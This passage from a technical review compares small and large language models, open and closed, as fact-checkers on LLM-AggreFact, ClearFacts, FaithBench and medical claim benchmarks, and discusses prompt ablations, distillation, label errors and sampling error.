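FacTax-Benchmark includes some SummEval summaries, on which the 4B model scores 87.1 and the 30B model 94.4. These are not the same 1,600 items Chen and colleagues used, but the scores make it even less likely that a 72B model from the previous Qwen generation could score no higher than 53.4 on SummEval.

### How much the prompt contributes

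Ye and colleagues also removed parts of the method to find out what each adds. When they removed both parts, they still asked the model to reason step by step, but only about whether the article supports the claim.

| Version of the method | 4B, LLM-AggreFact | 30B, LLM-AggreFact | 4B, FacTax | 30B, FacTax |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 75.6 | 76.3 | 73.0 | 78.0 |
| Without splitting the claim | 74.6 | 76.0 | 72.3 | 76.2 |
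| Without the four criteria | 73.1 | 75.9 | 71.6 | 76.5 |
| Without either | 72.1 | 74.7 | 69.4 | 74.8 |
| Both steps in one prompt | 73.7 | 74.4 | 70.2 | 72.3 |

On LLM-AggreFact, the method adds 3.5 points for the 4B model and 1.6 for the 30B model. This narrows the larger model's lead from 2.6 points with the plain prompt to 0.7 with the full method. Some of the larger model's advantage therefore comes from working out how to approach the task, which a good prompt can supply. On FacTax-Benchmark, however, the method helps both models about equally, and the gap stays near five points.

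The criteria help the smaller model more. Without them, the 4B model's score on LLM-AggreFact drops by 2.5 points and the 30B model's by only 0.4. Keeping the two steps separate also helps. When one long prompt combines them, the 30B model does slightly worse than with the plain prompt, perhaps because it has to keep track of several facts and several criteria at once.

The exact wording of the criteria has little effect on either model's accuracy, but enough to change the comparison between them. Ye and colleagues had ChatGPT and Gemini paraphrase the criteria. On LLM-AggreFact, the 30B model's lead over the 4B model shrank to 0.2 points with one paraphrase (75.9 against 75.7) and disappeared with the other (both scored 75.8). On FacTax-Benchmark, the lead stayed between 4.7 and 7.1 points. So there is decent evidence that the 30B model is better on that set of older summaries, but very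 little that it is better on LLM-AggreFact as a whole.

Document length does not seem to explain where the models fail. When Ye and colleagues divided each dataset into four groups by document length, the longest documents did not consistently produce the lowest scores. This is further evidence against Chen and colleagues' length-based explanation, although LLM-AggreFact documents average only about 560 tokens.

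### Longer reasoning

Qwen3 also comes in versions that write a long chain of thought before answering, and these did worse with the same method. On LLM-AggreFact, accuracy fell from 75.6 to 73.1 at 4B and from 76.3 to 74.5 at 30B, and on FacTax-Benchmark both sizes lost four points or more.

The reasoning versions also take much more computation to run. On LLM-AggreFact, the 4B model used an average of 2,133 tokens in its ordinary version and 17,025 in its reasoning version, while the 30B model used 1,024 and 5,782. The ordinary 30B model writes about half as many tokens as the ordinary 4B model and uses fewer active parameters for each one, so it needs only about a third of the computation to write its answers, provided there is enough memory to hold it.

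Reasoning may still be useful for checking summaries despite these results. The prompt already prescribes the steps, so the reasoning models had less to work out. Ye and colleagues don't report how those models performed with the plain prompt. The reasoning versions are also separately trained releases, and differences in training could account for part of the loss.

### Training the 0.6B model

The 0.6B model can hardly use the method without training, but distillation from the 30B model raises its average on LLM-AggreFact from 56.3 to 73.6. Ye and colleagues trained separate copies of the small model to split claims and to check facts.

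To train the splitter, they had the teacher split about 70,000 sentences and claims, then fine-tuned the small model to reproduce the splits. To train the checker, they had a language model alter facts to violate particular criteria, and the teacher wrote a rationale for each. Fine-tuning on about 32,000 of these rationales brought the average to 71.3.

The last stage used only cases that the small model got wrong and the teacher got right. Each case pairs the teacher's answer, y_c, with the small model's own wrong answer, y_r, for the same prompt x. The training minimizes

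$$L = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\big(\beta\,(s(x,y_c)-s(x,y_r))\big)\right]$$

where s is the log-probability that the small model gives an answer, β is a constant, and σ is a function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The loss falls as the teacher's answer becomes more probable relative to the wrong one. Plain fine-tuning only raises the probability of good answers, but this procedure, called direct preference optimization, also pushes down the model's own mistakes. It added 2.3 points on LLM-AggreFact and 5.4 on FacTax-Benchmark.

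A small model is enough for splitting claims. With the trained 0.6B checker, the average was 73.7 when the 30B model split the claims and 73.6 when the trained 0.6B splitter did.

The trained 0.6B model comes within 2.7 points of its teacher, but its training material came from the development portions of the same two benchmarks, whereas the 4B and 30B models had no training for the task. When Ye and colleagues left out the material from LLM-AggreFact, the score after the first stage of checker training dropped from 71.3 to 62.1. On documents unlike its training material, the 0.6B model may lose much of its gain, and the 4B model's general skill could be worth more than the two points that separate them here.

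### Other size series

A broader test shows a similar bend in the curve. *SLMJURY* (Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava, 2026) tested 16 open models from 0.6B to 14B parameters as judges of other models' work. In the main task, the judge received a question, a reference answer and another model's solution, and decided whether the solution was correct. This task is easier than grounded checking because the judge mostly has to compare two answers. The questions covered mathematics, science and general reasoning, and each judge gave 64,824 verdicts per setting.

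The judges also rated the 1,600 SummEval summaries from 1 to 5 on four qualities, including consistency with the article. The paper compares these ratings with human ratings using Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 if both put the summaries in the same order and 0 if the orders are unrelated. The table shows the results for the five Qwen3 models. The paper reports consistency separately only for the eight best judges.

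| Qwen3 model | Accuracy, one-word verdict (%) | Accuracy, after reasoning (%) | SummEval, four qualities | SummEval, consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 67.9 | 76.4 | 0.052 | – |
| 1.7B | 84.1 | 86.0 | 0.219 | – |
| 4B | 87.6 | 87.8 | 0.430 | 0.495 |
| 8B | 89.0 | 87.4 | 0.453 | 0.478 |
| 14B | 89.5 | 87.9 | 0.487 | 0.521 |

With one-word verdicts, accuracy rises by 19.6 points from 0.6B to 4B and by 1.9 points from 4B to 14B. When the models reason first, the 14B model leads the 4B model by only 0.1 points. The correlations on SummEval follow the same pattern, although the smallest models fail more completely there. On consistency, the only one of the four qualities that concerns factual support, the 8B model does slightly worse than the 4B model. The 4B model even beats the 14B model on another of the paper's measures, agreement on which summaries deserve a 4 or more, with a Cohen's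 kappa of 0.534 against 0.486.

The bend doesn't come at 4B in every family. With one-word verdicts, Llama judges still gain seven points between 3B and 8B, while Qwen2.5 judges gain nothing between 3B and 7B. When the Qwen2.5 judges reason first, they gain almost ten points. A small model that compares answers well may still be poor at checking summaries. Phi-4-mini, a Microsoft model with 3.8B parameters, is only 1.3 points behind the 14B Phi-4 on the main task of comparing answers, but its correlation on consistency is much lower, at 0.342 against 0.555.

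Label errors in the test may also explain some of the flattening on the main task. On HellaSwag, one of the task's datasets, nearly all the best judges score between 79% and 80%, whatever their size and whether or not they reason. A program assigned the labels by extracting the final answer from each solution, and errors in this process could produce such a ceiling. Laddha and colleagues instead attribute the similar scores to the common sense that the questions require. That seems less likely, because the judge is given the correct option, and a lack of common sense would probably not stop unrelated models at the same score.

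In *Can We Trust the Judges?*, Gharsallah, Robaldo and colleagues (2026) provide evidence on which part of a fact-checking system benefits from a large model. They took 100 questions with reference answers and made five versions of each answer, from a correct paraphrase to one full of errors. In one example, July 4, 1776 becomes August 5, 1776, then August 5, 1781, and by the last version the American colonies break away from Spain. A good checker should give each version a lower score than the one before. Kendall's tau measures how well it does this, and −1 is a perfect result.

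Six open models compared each version with the reference answer and rated it from 1 to 5. Their scores were only loosely related to their size. Llama 3.3 70B did best at −0.86, but Gemma 3 4B reached −0.79, ahead of a 24B Mistral model at −0.76 and a 7B Qwen2.5 at −0.72. These models belong to different families, so the differences in their scores reflect much besides size.

The researchers then used the language model only to split the text into statements and had a small entailment classifier judge them. Tau improved to −0.94 with Llama 3.3 70B as the splitter and to −0.96 with Gemma 3 12B. The confidence intervals overlap, so there is no measurable difference between the two models. This fits Ye and colleagues' finding that a 0.6B model can split claims about as well as a 30B one. The pipeline may have outperformed the judges partly because it scores answers by the share of correct statements,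 which can reflect smaller changes than the judges' whole-number scores from 1 to 5. The experiments date from 2025 and used answers to questions rather than summaries.

### The distance from closed models

Open models had caught up with GPT-4o on one summary test by 2024. *FineSurE* (Song, Su and colleagues, 2024) tested ten models on summaries from FRANK, a collection of 2,246 news summaries by nine older systems. The models had to sort each sentence into one of nine categories: seven kinds of error, "other error" and "no error". On the simpler question of whether a sentence contained any error, the open models Llama 3 70B and Gemma 2 27B reached balanced accuracies of 92.0% and 90.8%, compared with 91.8% for GPT-4o.

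Llama 2 70B, the same size as Llama 3 70B but a generation older, scored 56.5%. Mixtral 8x7B went from 50.7% to 78.7% after instruction tuning, which trains a model to follow requests without changing its size. For these models, training mattered at least as much as parameter count. Song and colleagues counted only answers in a usable format, which made up 98% of the answers from Llama 3 70B but 50% of those from the 2.7B Phi-2.

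On LLM-AggreFact, the open model Qwen3 30B scores 74.7 with a plain prompt, 1.2 points below GPT-4o's 75.9 with the same kind of prompt. With the full method, Qwen3 30B scores 0.4 points above GPT-4o with a plain prompt. *HalluGuard* (2025), a paper on small fact-checking models, reproduces the leaderboard's scores for two more closed models. Claude 3.5 Sonnet averages 77.2, which is 2.5 points above Qwen3 30B with a plain prompt, and GPT-4o mini averages 74.0. On the four summary datasets, Claude 3.5 Sonnet averages 75.2, only 0.4 points above Qwen3 30B with the full method.

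These closed models date from 2024, and their successors are better at the task. In *InFi-Check*, Bai, Si and colleagues (2026) compared newer ones on FRANK and on six datasets that are also part of LLM-AggreFact. They report balanced accuracy for FRANK and macro F1 for the other six, two of which consist of summaries. The FRANK scores are for prompts without worked examples, except the score for InFi-Checker, an 8B Qwen3 model that they fine-tuned.

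| Model | MediaSum | MeetingBank | Six-dataset average | FRANK |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Closed* | | | | |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 85.4 | 84.0 | 83.7 | 65.9 |
| GPT-5 | 80.2 | 87.6 | 85.9 | 76.5 |
| o3 | 82.9 | 83.8 | 84.8 | 75.5 |
| GPT-4.1 | 75.9 | 86.3 | 84.8 | 75.2 |
| GPT-4o | 71.5 | 76.9 | 78.0 | 74.4 |
| *Open* | | | | |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 65.5 | 82.9 | 79.5 | 67.0 |
| Qwen3 8B | 77.7 | 74.2 | 72.5 | 65.3 |
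| Llama 3.1 8B | 50.8 | 62.3 | 62.4 | 66.1 |
| InFi-Checker (Qwen3 8B) | 80.4 | 78.5 | 83.7 | 77.2 |

On the two summary datasets together, Qwen3 8B slightly outperforms GPT-4o but trails GPT-5 by 8.0 points and Claude 3.7 Sonnet by 8.8. A model that matches GPT-4o therefore no longer matches the best closed models. Across all six datasets together, Qwen3 8B trails GPT-5 by 13.4 points, so it is closer to GPT-5 on summaries than on the other material.

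The gap varies widely between datasets. DeepSeek-V3.2, a far larger open model, trails GPT-5 by 4.7 points on MeetingBank but by 14.7 on MediaSum, where it also trails Qwen3 8B by 12 points. MediaSum is one of the datasets on which Qwen3 4B beat the 30B version, so size seems to help little there. On FRANK, one worked example in the prompt raises DeepSeek-V3.2 to 77.1, higher than any of the closed models, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet does no better than the 8B models without an example.

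Bai and colleagues' F1 scores can't be compared with leaderboard scores, though their ranking of models can still be informative. They give the MiniCheck classifier a macro F1 of 72.9 on ExpertQA. Ye and colleagues list four MiniCheck versions, none with a balanced accuracy above 59.2 on that dataset. About 20% of the claims are unsupported, so a balanced accuracy of 59 limits the macro F1 to roughly 61. Bai and colleagues must therefore have used different items or calculated the score differently.

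The required answer format may also have lowered the small models' scores. Bai and colleagues asked the models that had not been fine-tuned to give evidence, an error type, a justification and a correction for each sentence, in a set layout. On their own benchmark, a program could read only 24% of Llama 3.1 8B's answers. Fine-tuning on 15,660 synthetic examples taught InFi-Checker both the layout and the task, and cut the gap with GPT-5 on the two summary datasets from 8.0 to 4.5 points.

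The models ranked differently when they had to name the kind of error. On that benchmark of 519 claims, some with inserted errors and some without, GPT-5 averaged 49.1% across the seven labels, slightly above Qwen3 8B's 47.9% and well below GPT-4o's 60.5%. GPT-5 labeled only 41% of the error-free claims as error-free. Human reviewers found overlooked errors in two of 20 claims labeled error-free, so GPT-5 may sometimes have been right, but not often enough to explain such a low rate. A model that can tell supported claims from unsupported ones evidently may still choose the wrong label when it has to name the error.

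*GauntletScore* (2026) gives an idea of the best results on LLM-AggreFact in November 2026. Its fact-checking system averages 79.5, level with the best published checkers and 3.2 points above Qwen3 30B with the full method. On the four summary datasets, the gap is only 1.8 points. Both gaps are to a specialized system, not to a newer closed model with an ordinary prompt.

GPT-5 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet are the most recent closed models with a usable comparison to small open models on summaries. Both already have successors, which may not have comparable LLM-AggreFact scores yet. These studies also don't compare GPT-5 with a well-prompted open model of around 30B on the same summaries. The eight-point gap applies to an 8B model with a demanding prompt, and it could be considerably smaller for a larger open model with a better prompt.

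## How wrong labels and small test sets distort the comparison

The scores so far treat every human label as correct, so a fact-checker loses points whenever it disagrees with a wrong one. In June 2025, researchers released ClearFacts, a set of fact-checking examples with corrected labels, and GrayFacts, a set of examples too ambiguous to label. Both come from 1,749 examples sampled from 14 benchmarks. Eleven of the benchmarks are the datasets in LLM-AggreFact, and another is SciFact. The other two, HoVer and CoverBench, contain harder claims. HoVer's claims combine facts from several Wikipedia articles, and many of CoverBench's concern tables or financial data.

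### Finding the suspect labels

The ClearFacts researchers first had Llama 3.1 405B, a large open model, screen out opinions and claims too vague to check, such as "Employees have 52 days to accept." They also dropped claims that mostly copied the document and balanced the number of claims labeled supported and unsupported.

To find suspect labels, they used the verdicts and written reasoning of four models: o3-mini, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 3.1 405B. GPT-4o mini graded each piece of reasoning on whether it covered the whole claim, whether its steps were sound and whether it led to the stated verdict. This left 344 examples in which a model gave plausible reasoning against the human label.

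Two researchers from a group of five inspected each of these examples by hand. They read the document, the claim and the model's reasoning, then judged whether the reasoning was correct and whether anything in it was debatable. If both accepted the reasoning and found nothing debatable, they concluded that the original label was wrong. If both rejected it and found nothing debatable, they attributed the error to the model. After rechecking many of their disagreements to rule out slips, they treated all other cases as ambiguous. In the first round, the two annotators agreed on only 52.4% of the examples.

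They found 117 wrong labels (6.7% of the sample) and 159 ambiguous examples (9.1%). In the other 68 cases the model was wrong, most often because it had missed a detail of the claim. In one ambiguous example, a betting company deleted an offensive tweet, and its spokesperson said, "It was a joke, and no offense was meant." The claim was that the company had apologized, and reasonable readers can disagree about whether it had.

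The researchers warn against applying these percentages to the full benchmarks, since they had filtered and rebalanced the examples.

### Scores before and after the corrections

ClearFacts contains the corrected labels and leaves out the ambiguous examples. The table gives each model's macro F1 on the original sample and on ClearFacts when prompted without worked examples. It excludes the four models that had helped find the errors.

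| Model | Original labels | ClearFacts | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 76.0 | 86.0 | +10.0 |
| o1 | 72.7 | 85.4 | +12.7 |
| R1-Qwen2.5 32B | 70.8 | 82.9 | +12.1 |
| R1-Llama 3.3 70B | 69.7 | 81.7 | +12.0 |
| MiniCheck 7B | 73.4 | 81.2 | +7.8 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 68.9 | 81.2 | +12.3 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 67.7 | 79.5 | +11.8 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 66.9 | 78.1 | +11.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 59.0 | 67.2 | +8.2 |

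Every score rises, but Llama 3.1 8B gains less than the larger models. Its gap to Llama 3.3 70B grows from 7.9 to 10.9 points, and its gap to o1 grows from 13.7 to 18.2. The original labels therefore understated the advantage of the larger models. The gap between open and closed models changes less consistently, as Llama 3.3 70B falls further behind o1 but moves slightly closer to Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

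The two R1 models, versions of Llama and Qwen trained on the long reasoning of DeepSeek's R1, beat their ordinary counterparts on ClearFacts by 3.6 and 1.7 points. Ye and colleagues found that reasoning versions of Qwen3 did worse, but the prompt they used already laid out the steps.

MiniCheck, the small classifier, drops from second place to fifth, going from slightly ahead of o1 to 4.2 points behind it. *Pervasive Annotation Errors Break Text-to-SQL Benchmarks and Leaderboards* (2026) reports similar reshuffling among systems that turn questions into database queries, with only a weak correlation between rankings before and after label corrections.

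### Why wrong labels shrink a gap

Suppose that a fact-checker gives the right verdict on a share A of the claims, and that a share e of the labels is wrong at random. A right verdict earns a point only if the label is also right, which happens with probability 1 − e. A wrong verdict earns a point if the label happens to be wrong too, which happens with probability e. The measured accuracy is then

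$$A' = A(1-e) + (1-A)e = e + (1-2e)A$$

For two fact-checkers tested on the same labels, the first e cancels out and the measured gap is

$$A'_2 - A'_1 = (1-2e)(A_2 - A_1)$$

If 10% of the labels are wrong, fact-checkers that are really 90% and 80% accurate score 82% and 74%, so the measured gap between them is 8 points instead of 10.

This formula predicts the changes in the ClearFacts scores fairly well. In the original sample, 6.7% of the labels were wrong and 9.1% were ambiguous. Counting half of the ambiguous labels as wrong makes e about 11.3% and the factor about 0.775. The 10.9-point gap between the two Llama models should then have been 8.4 points on the original labels, and it was 7.9. For Llama 3.1 8B and o1, the predicted gap is 14.1 points and the measured gap was 13.7. The formula is for plain accuracy, but macro F1 behaves similarly when the two labels are about equally common.

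Random labeling errors shrink a lead but don't on average reverse it, so they can't explain MiniCheck's fall. The corrections mostly went in one direction, with unsupported labels falling from 873 to 693 while supported ones rose slightly. MiniCheck is stricter than most of the language models. It accepted 56% of the GrayFacts claims, whereas Llama 3.3 70B accepted more than 80%. On the original sample, the annotators were as strict as MiniCheck, which raised its score, but it lost that gain once the labels changed.

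When one label is rare, a few labeling errors distort balanced accuracy far more. Let s be the share of "supported" labels that are wrong and u the share of "unsupported" labels that are wrong. If the errors are random within each group, the measured gap in balanced accuracy between two models is the true gap multiplied by 1 − s − u. Suppose a test set has 900 supported and 100 unsupported claims, and 5% of the labels in each group are flipped. The "unsupported" group now has 95 correct labels and 45 wrong ones, so u is 32%. Since s is under 1%, the measured gap is about 0.67 times the true gap.

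### Uneven damage across datasets

The corrections fell heavily on some datasets and barely touched others.

| Dataset | Unsupported, before | Unsupported, after | Supported, before | Supported, after | Ambiguous |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AggreFact-CNN | 47 | 21 | 47 | 62 | 12 |
| AggreFact-XSum | 50 | 49 | 50 | 42 | 9 |
| MediaSum | 50 | 31 | 50 | 56 | 13 |
| MeetingBank | 50 | 33 | 50 | 56 | 11 |
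| ExpertQA | 50 | 29 | 50 | 57 | 14 |
| CoverBench | 131 | 99 | 134 | 139 | 27 |
| HoVer | 150 | 133 | 150 | 148 | 19 |
| SciFact | 45 | 47 | 45 | 42 | 1 |

On AggreFact-CNN, more than half of the 47 examples originally labeled "unsupported" lost that label. About 15 changed to "supported", and most of the ambiguous examples probably came from these 47 too. The 47 may be most of the unsupported claims in the dataset's full test set. On SciFact, a few labels changed and only one example was ambiguous.

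For these counts, the formula gives a factor of about 0.56 for AggreFact-CNN and 0.94 for SciFact. A true gap of 20 points would appear as about 11 points on AggreFact-CNN and 19 on SciFact. This shrinkage may explain part of the difference that Chen and colleagues found between summaries and medical claims, but it can't reduce a 20-point gain to the 0.6 points they measured for Qwen2.5. AggreFact-XSum also kept nearly all its unsupported labels, so the problem doesn't affect all summaries.

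### Whether the corrections favor the models

ClearFacts used four models to choose which labels to recheck, so a wrong label went unchecked if the models made the same mistake as the annotator. Corrections could therefore only move labels toward the four models' answers, which favors any model that tends to give similar answers. The annotators also read a model's reasoning before deciding, which may have swayed them. Their instructions encouraged them to ask ChatGPT for help but warned them not to trust it fully.

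As precautions, the researchers required two annotators to agree before changing a label, set debatable cases aside and excluded the four models from the ranking. The annotators rejected the model's reasoning in 68 cases, so they weren't approving it automatically. The researchers also say preliminary experiments suggested few errors among the examples they did not inspect.

Some of the remaining models are related to the four that were excluded. OpenAI makes o1 as well as GPT-4o and o3-mini, and Llama 3.3 70B belongs to the same family as the 405B model. But the results don't show a family advantage. Qwen2.5 32B, which has no relative among the four, gained almost as much as o1, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet stayed in first place. Strong models do tend to agree with one another, though, so selecting labels by their disagreement may still have somewhat exaggerated the gap between strong and weak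 models.

A blind recheck suggests that many of the errors are real. In *Are LLMs Better than Reported?*, Nahum, Calderon and colleagues (2024) had a group of models relabel 160 examples from each of four datasets on factual consistency. Two of the researchers then judged every example where the models disagreed with the original label, without seeing either label. Between 6% and 21% of the original labels were wrong, depending on the dataset. For example, the original annotators had marked "She is the nominee in 2016" as unsupported by a passage that describes Hillary Clinton as the Democratic nominee in 2016.

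The error rate was 16.9% in the summary dataset, whose annotations are also one of AggreFact's nine collections. Across all four datasets, the blind experts sided with the models in about 46% of the disagreements. In ClearFacts, the annotators sided with the model in 117 of the 185 cases they considered clear, or 63%. This rate may be higher because reading the reasoning influenced the annotators, or just because GPT-4o mini had already removed the weaker objections.

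Nahum and colleagues also checked only disagreements, so their method can miss the same shared mistakes. *Fixing FOLIO and MALLS* (2026) corrected two datasets of sentences translated into formal logic. Its annotators could not see the tested models' outputs, so a model's reasoning could not sway them. Estimating how many errors the models fail to flag would also require rechecking a random sample of the unflagged labels.

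GrayFacts is less useful as evidence about the models. Their macro F1 on it ranges from 7.5 to 30.9, far below what guessing would give on balanced labels. The selection alone would produce low scores, because an example could enter GrayFacts only if a model had contradicted its label. The researchers suspect that the benchmarks label ambiguous claims by different rules, which may also be true.

### Summaries that divide annotators

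Bao, Li and colleagues encountered ambiguous labels in *FaithBench* (2024), eight months before ClearFacts. They collected summaries by ten language models, including GPT-4o, Llama 3.1 70B and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and focused on those where five popular detection systems disagreed. The final version (2025) contains 750 summaries of 75 passages.

Eleven annotators, most of them specialists in the subject, marked unsupported passages in the summaries. Besides "unwanted" for errors, they had two labels for gray areas. "Questionable" meant people might disagree about whether the passage was an error, and "benign" meant the source didn't support the statement but common knowledge or logic did. When only the clearest labels counted, the annotators' agreement was 0.749 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. With "questionable" as a separate category, it fell to 0.582. In the first round, before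 the annotators discussed their differences, it was sometimes as low as 0.

The best detector, RAGAS, which splits a summary into statements and checks them with GPT-4o, reached a balanced accuracy of 62.3%. OpenAI's o1-mini scored 61.2% and GPT-4o 56.2% with a simple prompt. Three versions of MiniCheck scored between 50.1% and 55.2%. These scores are lower than they would be on summaries in general, because Bao and colleagues sought out difficult ones on which five detectors, including GPT-4o, contradicted each other. No open general-purpose language model was among the detectors tested, so the results don't show whether size helps on such cases.

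Labels also depend on the scoring rule. Bao and colleagues count benign additions (true statements that the document doesn't back) as supported, while LLM-AggreFact would count them as unsupported. The choice of rule would reverse the label on about 21% of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's summaries, because their worst flaw was a benign addition.

### Chance differences in small test sets

Even with perfect labels, a score depends on which claims are in the test. The RoBERTa version of MiniCheck scored 55.0% on the 660 summaries in the preprint of *FaithBench* and 52.0% on the final 750. The size of this chance variation in balanced accuracy depends mainly on how many examples have the rarer label.

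Let p₁ be the share of supported claims judged correctly and p₀ the share of unsupported claims judged correctly, with n₁ and n₀ claims in the two groups. The standard error of the balanced accuracy is then

$$SE = \frac{1}{2}\sqrt{\frac{p_1(1-p_1)}{n_1}+\frac{p_0(1-p_0)}{n_0}}$$

AggreFact-CNN has 558 claims, of which about 57 are unsupported and 501 supported. If a fact-checker gets 70% right in both groups, the term under the root is 0.0004 for supported claims and 0.0037 for unsupported ones. The standard error is then 3.2 points, and multiplying it by 1.96 gives a 95% margin of plus or minus 6.3 points. If the fact-checker catches half of the unsupported claims instead, the margin is 6.8 points. Almost all of this uncertainty comes from the 57 unsupported claims. Catching one more of them raises the score by nearly 0.9 points, so catching two more raises it by about as much as the difference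 between Qwen3 4B and 30B on this dataset.

COVID-Fact has 4,086 claims, about 1,296 of them supported and 2,790 unsupported. The same fact-checker would have a margin of error of 1.5 points on this dataset. A five-point difference between models is therefore weak evidence on AggreFact-CNN but strong evidence on COVID-Fact.

These margins are for one model's score. Two models tested on the same claims often get the same ones wrong, so the difference between their scores varies less than it would if they were tested on separate claims. Calculating an exact margin for that difference requires each model's individual verdicts, which papers rarely include. Averaging over datasets also narrows the margin. Under the same assumptions, it is about 1.2 points for the overall average of the original ten datasets in LLM-AggreFact.

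Sampling error can't explain the 15-point difference between the two measurements of Llama 3.3 70B on AggreFact-CNN, since both appear to use the same claims. But it does affect the ClearFacts rankings, where each score is based on about 1,590 examples and has a margin of error of nearly two points. The order of the models that scored between 81.2 and 82.9 is therefore uncertain. The evidence that MiniCheck scored below o1 is stronger than the evidence for its exact rank.

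### Worked examples and harder claims

The ClearFacts researchers also tested the models with nine worked examples in the prompt, three for each of the labels "attributable", "not attributable" and "contradictory". The table gives macro F1 with and without these examples. The last four columns give the results for each part of ClearFacts, with the examples included for the language models. MiniCheck and the researchers' own classifier, ClearCheck, don't use examples.

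| Model | Without examples | With examples | LLM-AggreFact | SciFact | CoverBench | HoVer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | 85.4 | 88.7 | 90.9 | 93.2 | 78.5 | 87.9 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | – | 86.5 | 89.1 | 89.8 | 77.3 | 84.3 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 78.1 | 84.8 | 86.8 | 93.2 | 75.0 | 83.3 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 81.2 | 83.9 | 86.3 | 92.2 | 73.1 | 81.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 67.2 | 73.9 | 76.1 | 87–88 | 63.7 | 70.7 |
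| ClearCheck 8B | 83.8 | – | 87.1 | 87.5 | 67.9 | 84.3 |
| MiniCheck 7B | 81.2 | – | 86.7 | 89.8 | 60.0 | 76.8 |

One table in the ClearFacts paper lists Qwen2.5 32B's score with examples as 81.2, but that is its score without them. The detailed results list its score with examples as 83.9.

Adding examples to the prompt cuts the gap between Llama 3.3 70B and o1 from 7.3 to 3.9 points. The gap between the 8B and 70B Llama models stays at 10.9 because both gain 6.7 points. The choice of examples matters little, since Llama 3.1 8B scored between 73.4 and 75.1 with four other sets. However, the prompt with examples also has stricter instructions. The plain prompt lets the model accept a claim that the document "strongly" implies, while with the longer one, the model must reject a claim if any information is missing. Some of the improvement may come from this change.

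Llama 3.1 405B's score should be treated with some caution because it was one of the models used to select labels for correction. More recent open models do about as well. *TriQua* (Liu, Thoma and Rettinger, 2026) reports F1 scores on ClearFacts of 87.6 for Qwen3.5 122B and 86.2 for Qwen3.5 397B, both with worked examples. The difference between them is within the margin of error. The 122B model scores only about a point below o1, but o1 dates from 2024 and is no longer among the best closed models.

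On SciFact, Llama 3.3 70B scores the same as o1, and even Llama 3.1 8B is only five or six points behind. This part has just 89 claims, so small differences mean little. Llama 3.1 8B scored 86.0 there without any examples, whereas Chen and colleagues measured 62.2 for Llama 3 8B on the full dataset. The model versions and the claims differ, but a gap this large adds to the suspicion that Chen and colleagues' prompt lowered the small models' scores.

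The classifiers trail the large models mainly on claims that require several reasoning steps. MiniCheck is about four points behind o1 on the LLM-AggreFact part, but 11 behind on HoVer and 18 on CoverBench. Llama 3.1 8B trails o1 by nearly as much on the LLM-AggreFact part as on the multi-step claims, so its weakness isn't limited to complex reasoning.

Training can make up much of the difference on multi-step claims. The researchers created ClearCheck by fine-tuning Llama 3.1 8B on 57,000 existing examples and 25,200 synthetic ones. For the synthetic examples, a language model extracted a fact from a Wikipedia article, wrote a question about it and looked up the answer in another article. It repeated this several times and combined the facts into one claim. The researchers made unsupported versions by removing some of the source documents or changing a detail.

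ClearCheck scored 83.8 overall, and the same model without the synthetic examples scored 81.1. Most of the improvement was on CoverBench and HoVer. ClearCheck scored 10 points higher than Llama 3.1 8B with worked examples and about the same as Qwen2.5 32B, although it was more than five points behind the 32B model on CoverBench.

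## Checking medical claims when the evidence is supplied

The largest gain from size in the GraphCheck study was on SciFact, where Qwen2.5 72B scored 32 points higher than the 7B model. But SciFact is a fairly easy test of medical evidence, because each claim is a single sentence and the model compares it with one abstract. Many medical questions depend on several studies that disagree, or on details in a long article, and larger models may not have the same advantage on those questions.

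### Matching a claim to a study

To check a medical claim against a study, a model has to confirm that both concern the same kind of patients and the same treatment, comparison and outcome. It then has to compare the direction and size of the effect in the claim and the study.

*Can Large Language Models Match the Conclusions of Systematic Reviews?* (Polzak, Lozano and colleagues, 2025) uses a trial that gave children with acute middle-ear infections ibuprofen, acetaminophen or a placebo. After 48 hours, 7% of the ibuprofen group were still in pain, compared with 25% of the placebo group, a statistically significant difference. Acetaminophen did not differ significantly from the placebo. The table applies these results to five invented claims.

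| Claim | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Ibuprofen relieves children's ear pain better than a placebo. | Supported | Patients, treatment, comparison, outcome and direction all match. |
| Ibuprofen leaves more children in pain than a placebo. | Contradicted | The direction is reversed. |
| Ibuprofen relieves adults' ear pain better than a placebo. | Not enough evidence | The trial treated only children. |
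| Ibuprofen shortens ear infections in children. | Not enough evidence | The result is about pain, not the length of the infection. |
| Compared with a placebo, ibuprofen cuts the share of children in pain by 18%. | Contradicted | The difference is 18 percentage points, a 72% reduction. |

The trial counted children who were still in pain, so a lower number means more relief. A model that misses this would reverse the verdict on the first two claims.

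The claim that acetaminophen works no better than a placebo would be harder to label. The trial found no significant difference, but a small trial can miss a real effect, so the right verdict depends on how precise the result was.

### Three small models on SciFact and CliniFact

*An Experimental Study of Hybrid Retrieval, NLI and Open-source LLMs* (Lakshmi Narayanan, Narenkarthik and Naren Kumar, November 2026) compared three open models of 7B or 8B parameters on 2,035 claims, 448 from SciFact and 1,587 from CliniFact. *A dataset for evaluating clinical research claims in large language models* (Zhang, Bornet and colleagues, 2025) introduced CliniFact, which was built from the outcome measures and results of 992 clinical trials and links each claim to a publication.

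A search program picked the five sentences most relevant to each claim. All three models received these sentences and the same prompt, without worked examples. The table shows macro F1 over three labels and the share of each kind of claim that the models labeled correctly. The last column gives the approximate balanced accuracy, calculated from the published counts after merging "contradicted" and "not enough evidence" into "unsupported".

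| Model | Macro F1 | Supported | Contradicted | Not enough evidence | Balanced accuracy, two labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B | 79.4 | 63% | 80% | 96% | 80 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 72.0 | 74% | 39% | 93% | 83 |
| Mistral 7B | 63.9 | 82% | 27% | 80% | 81 |

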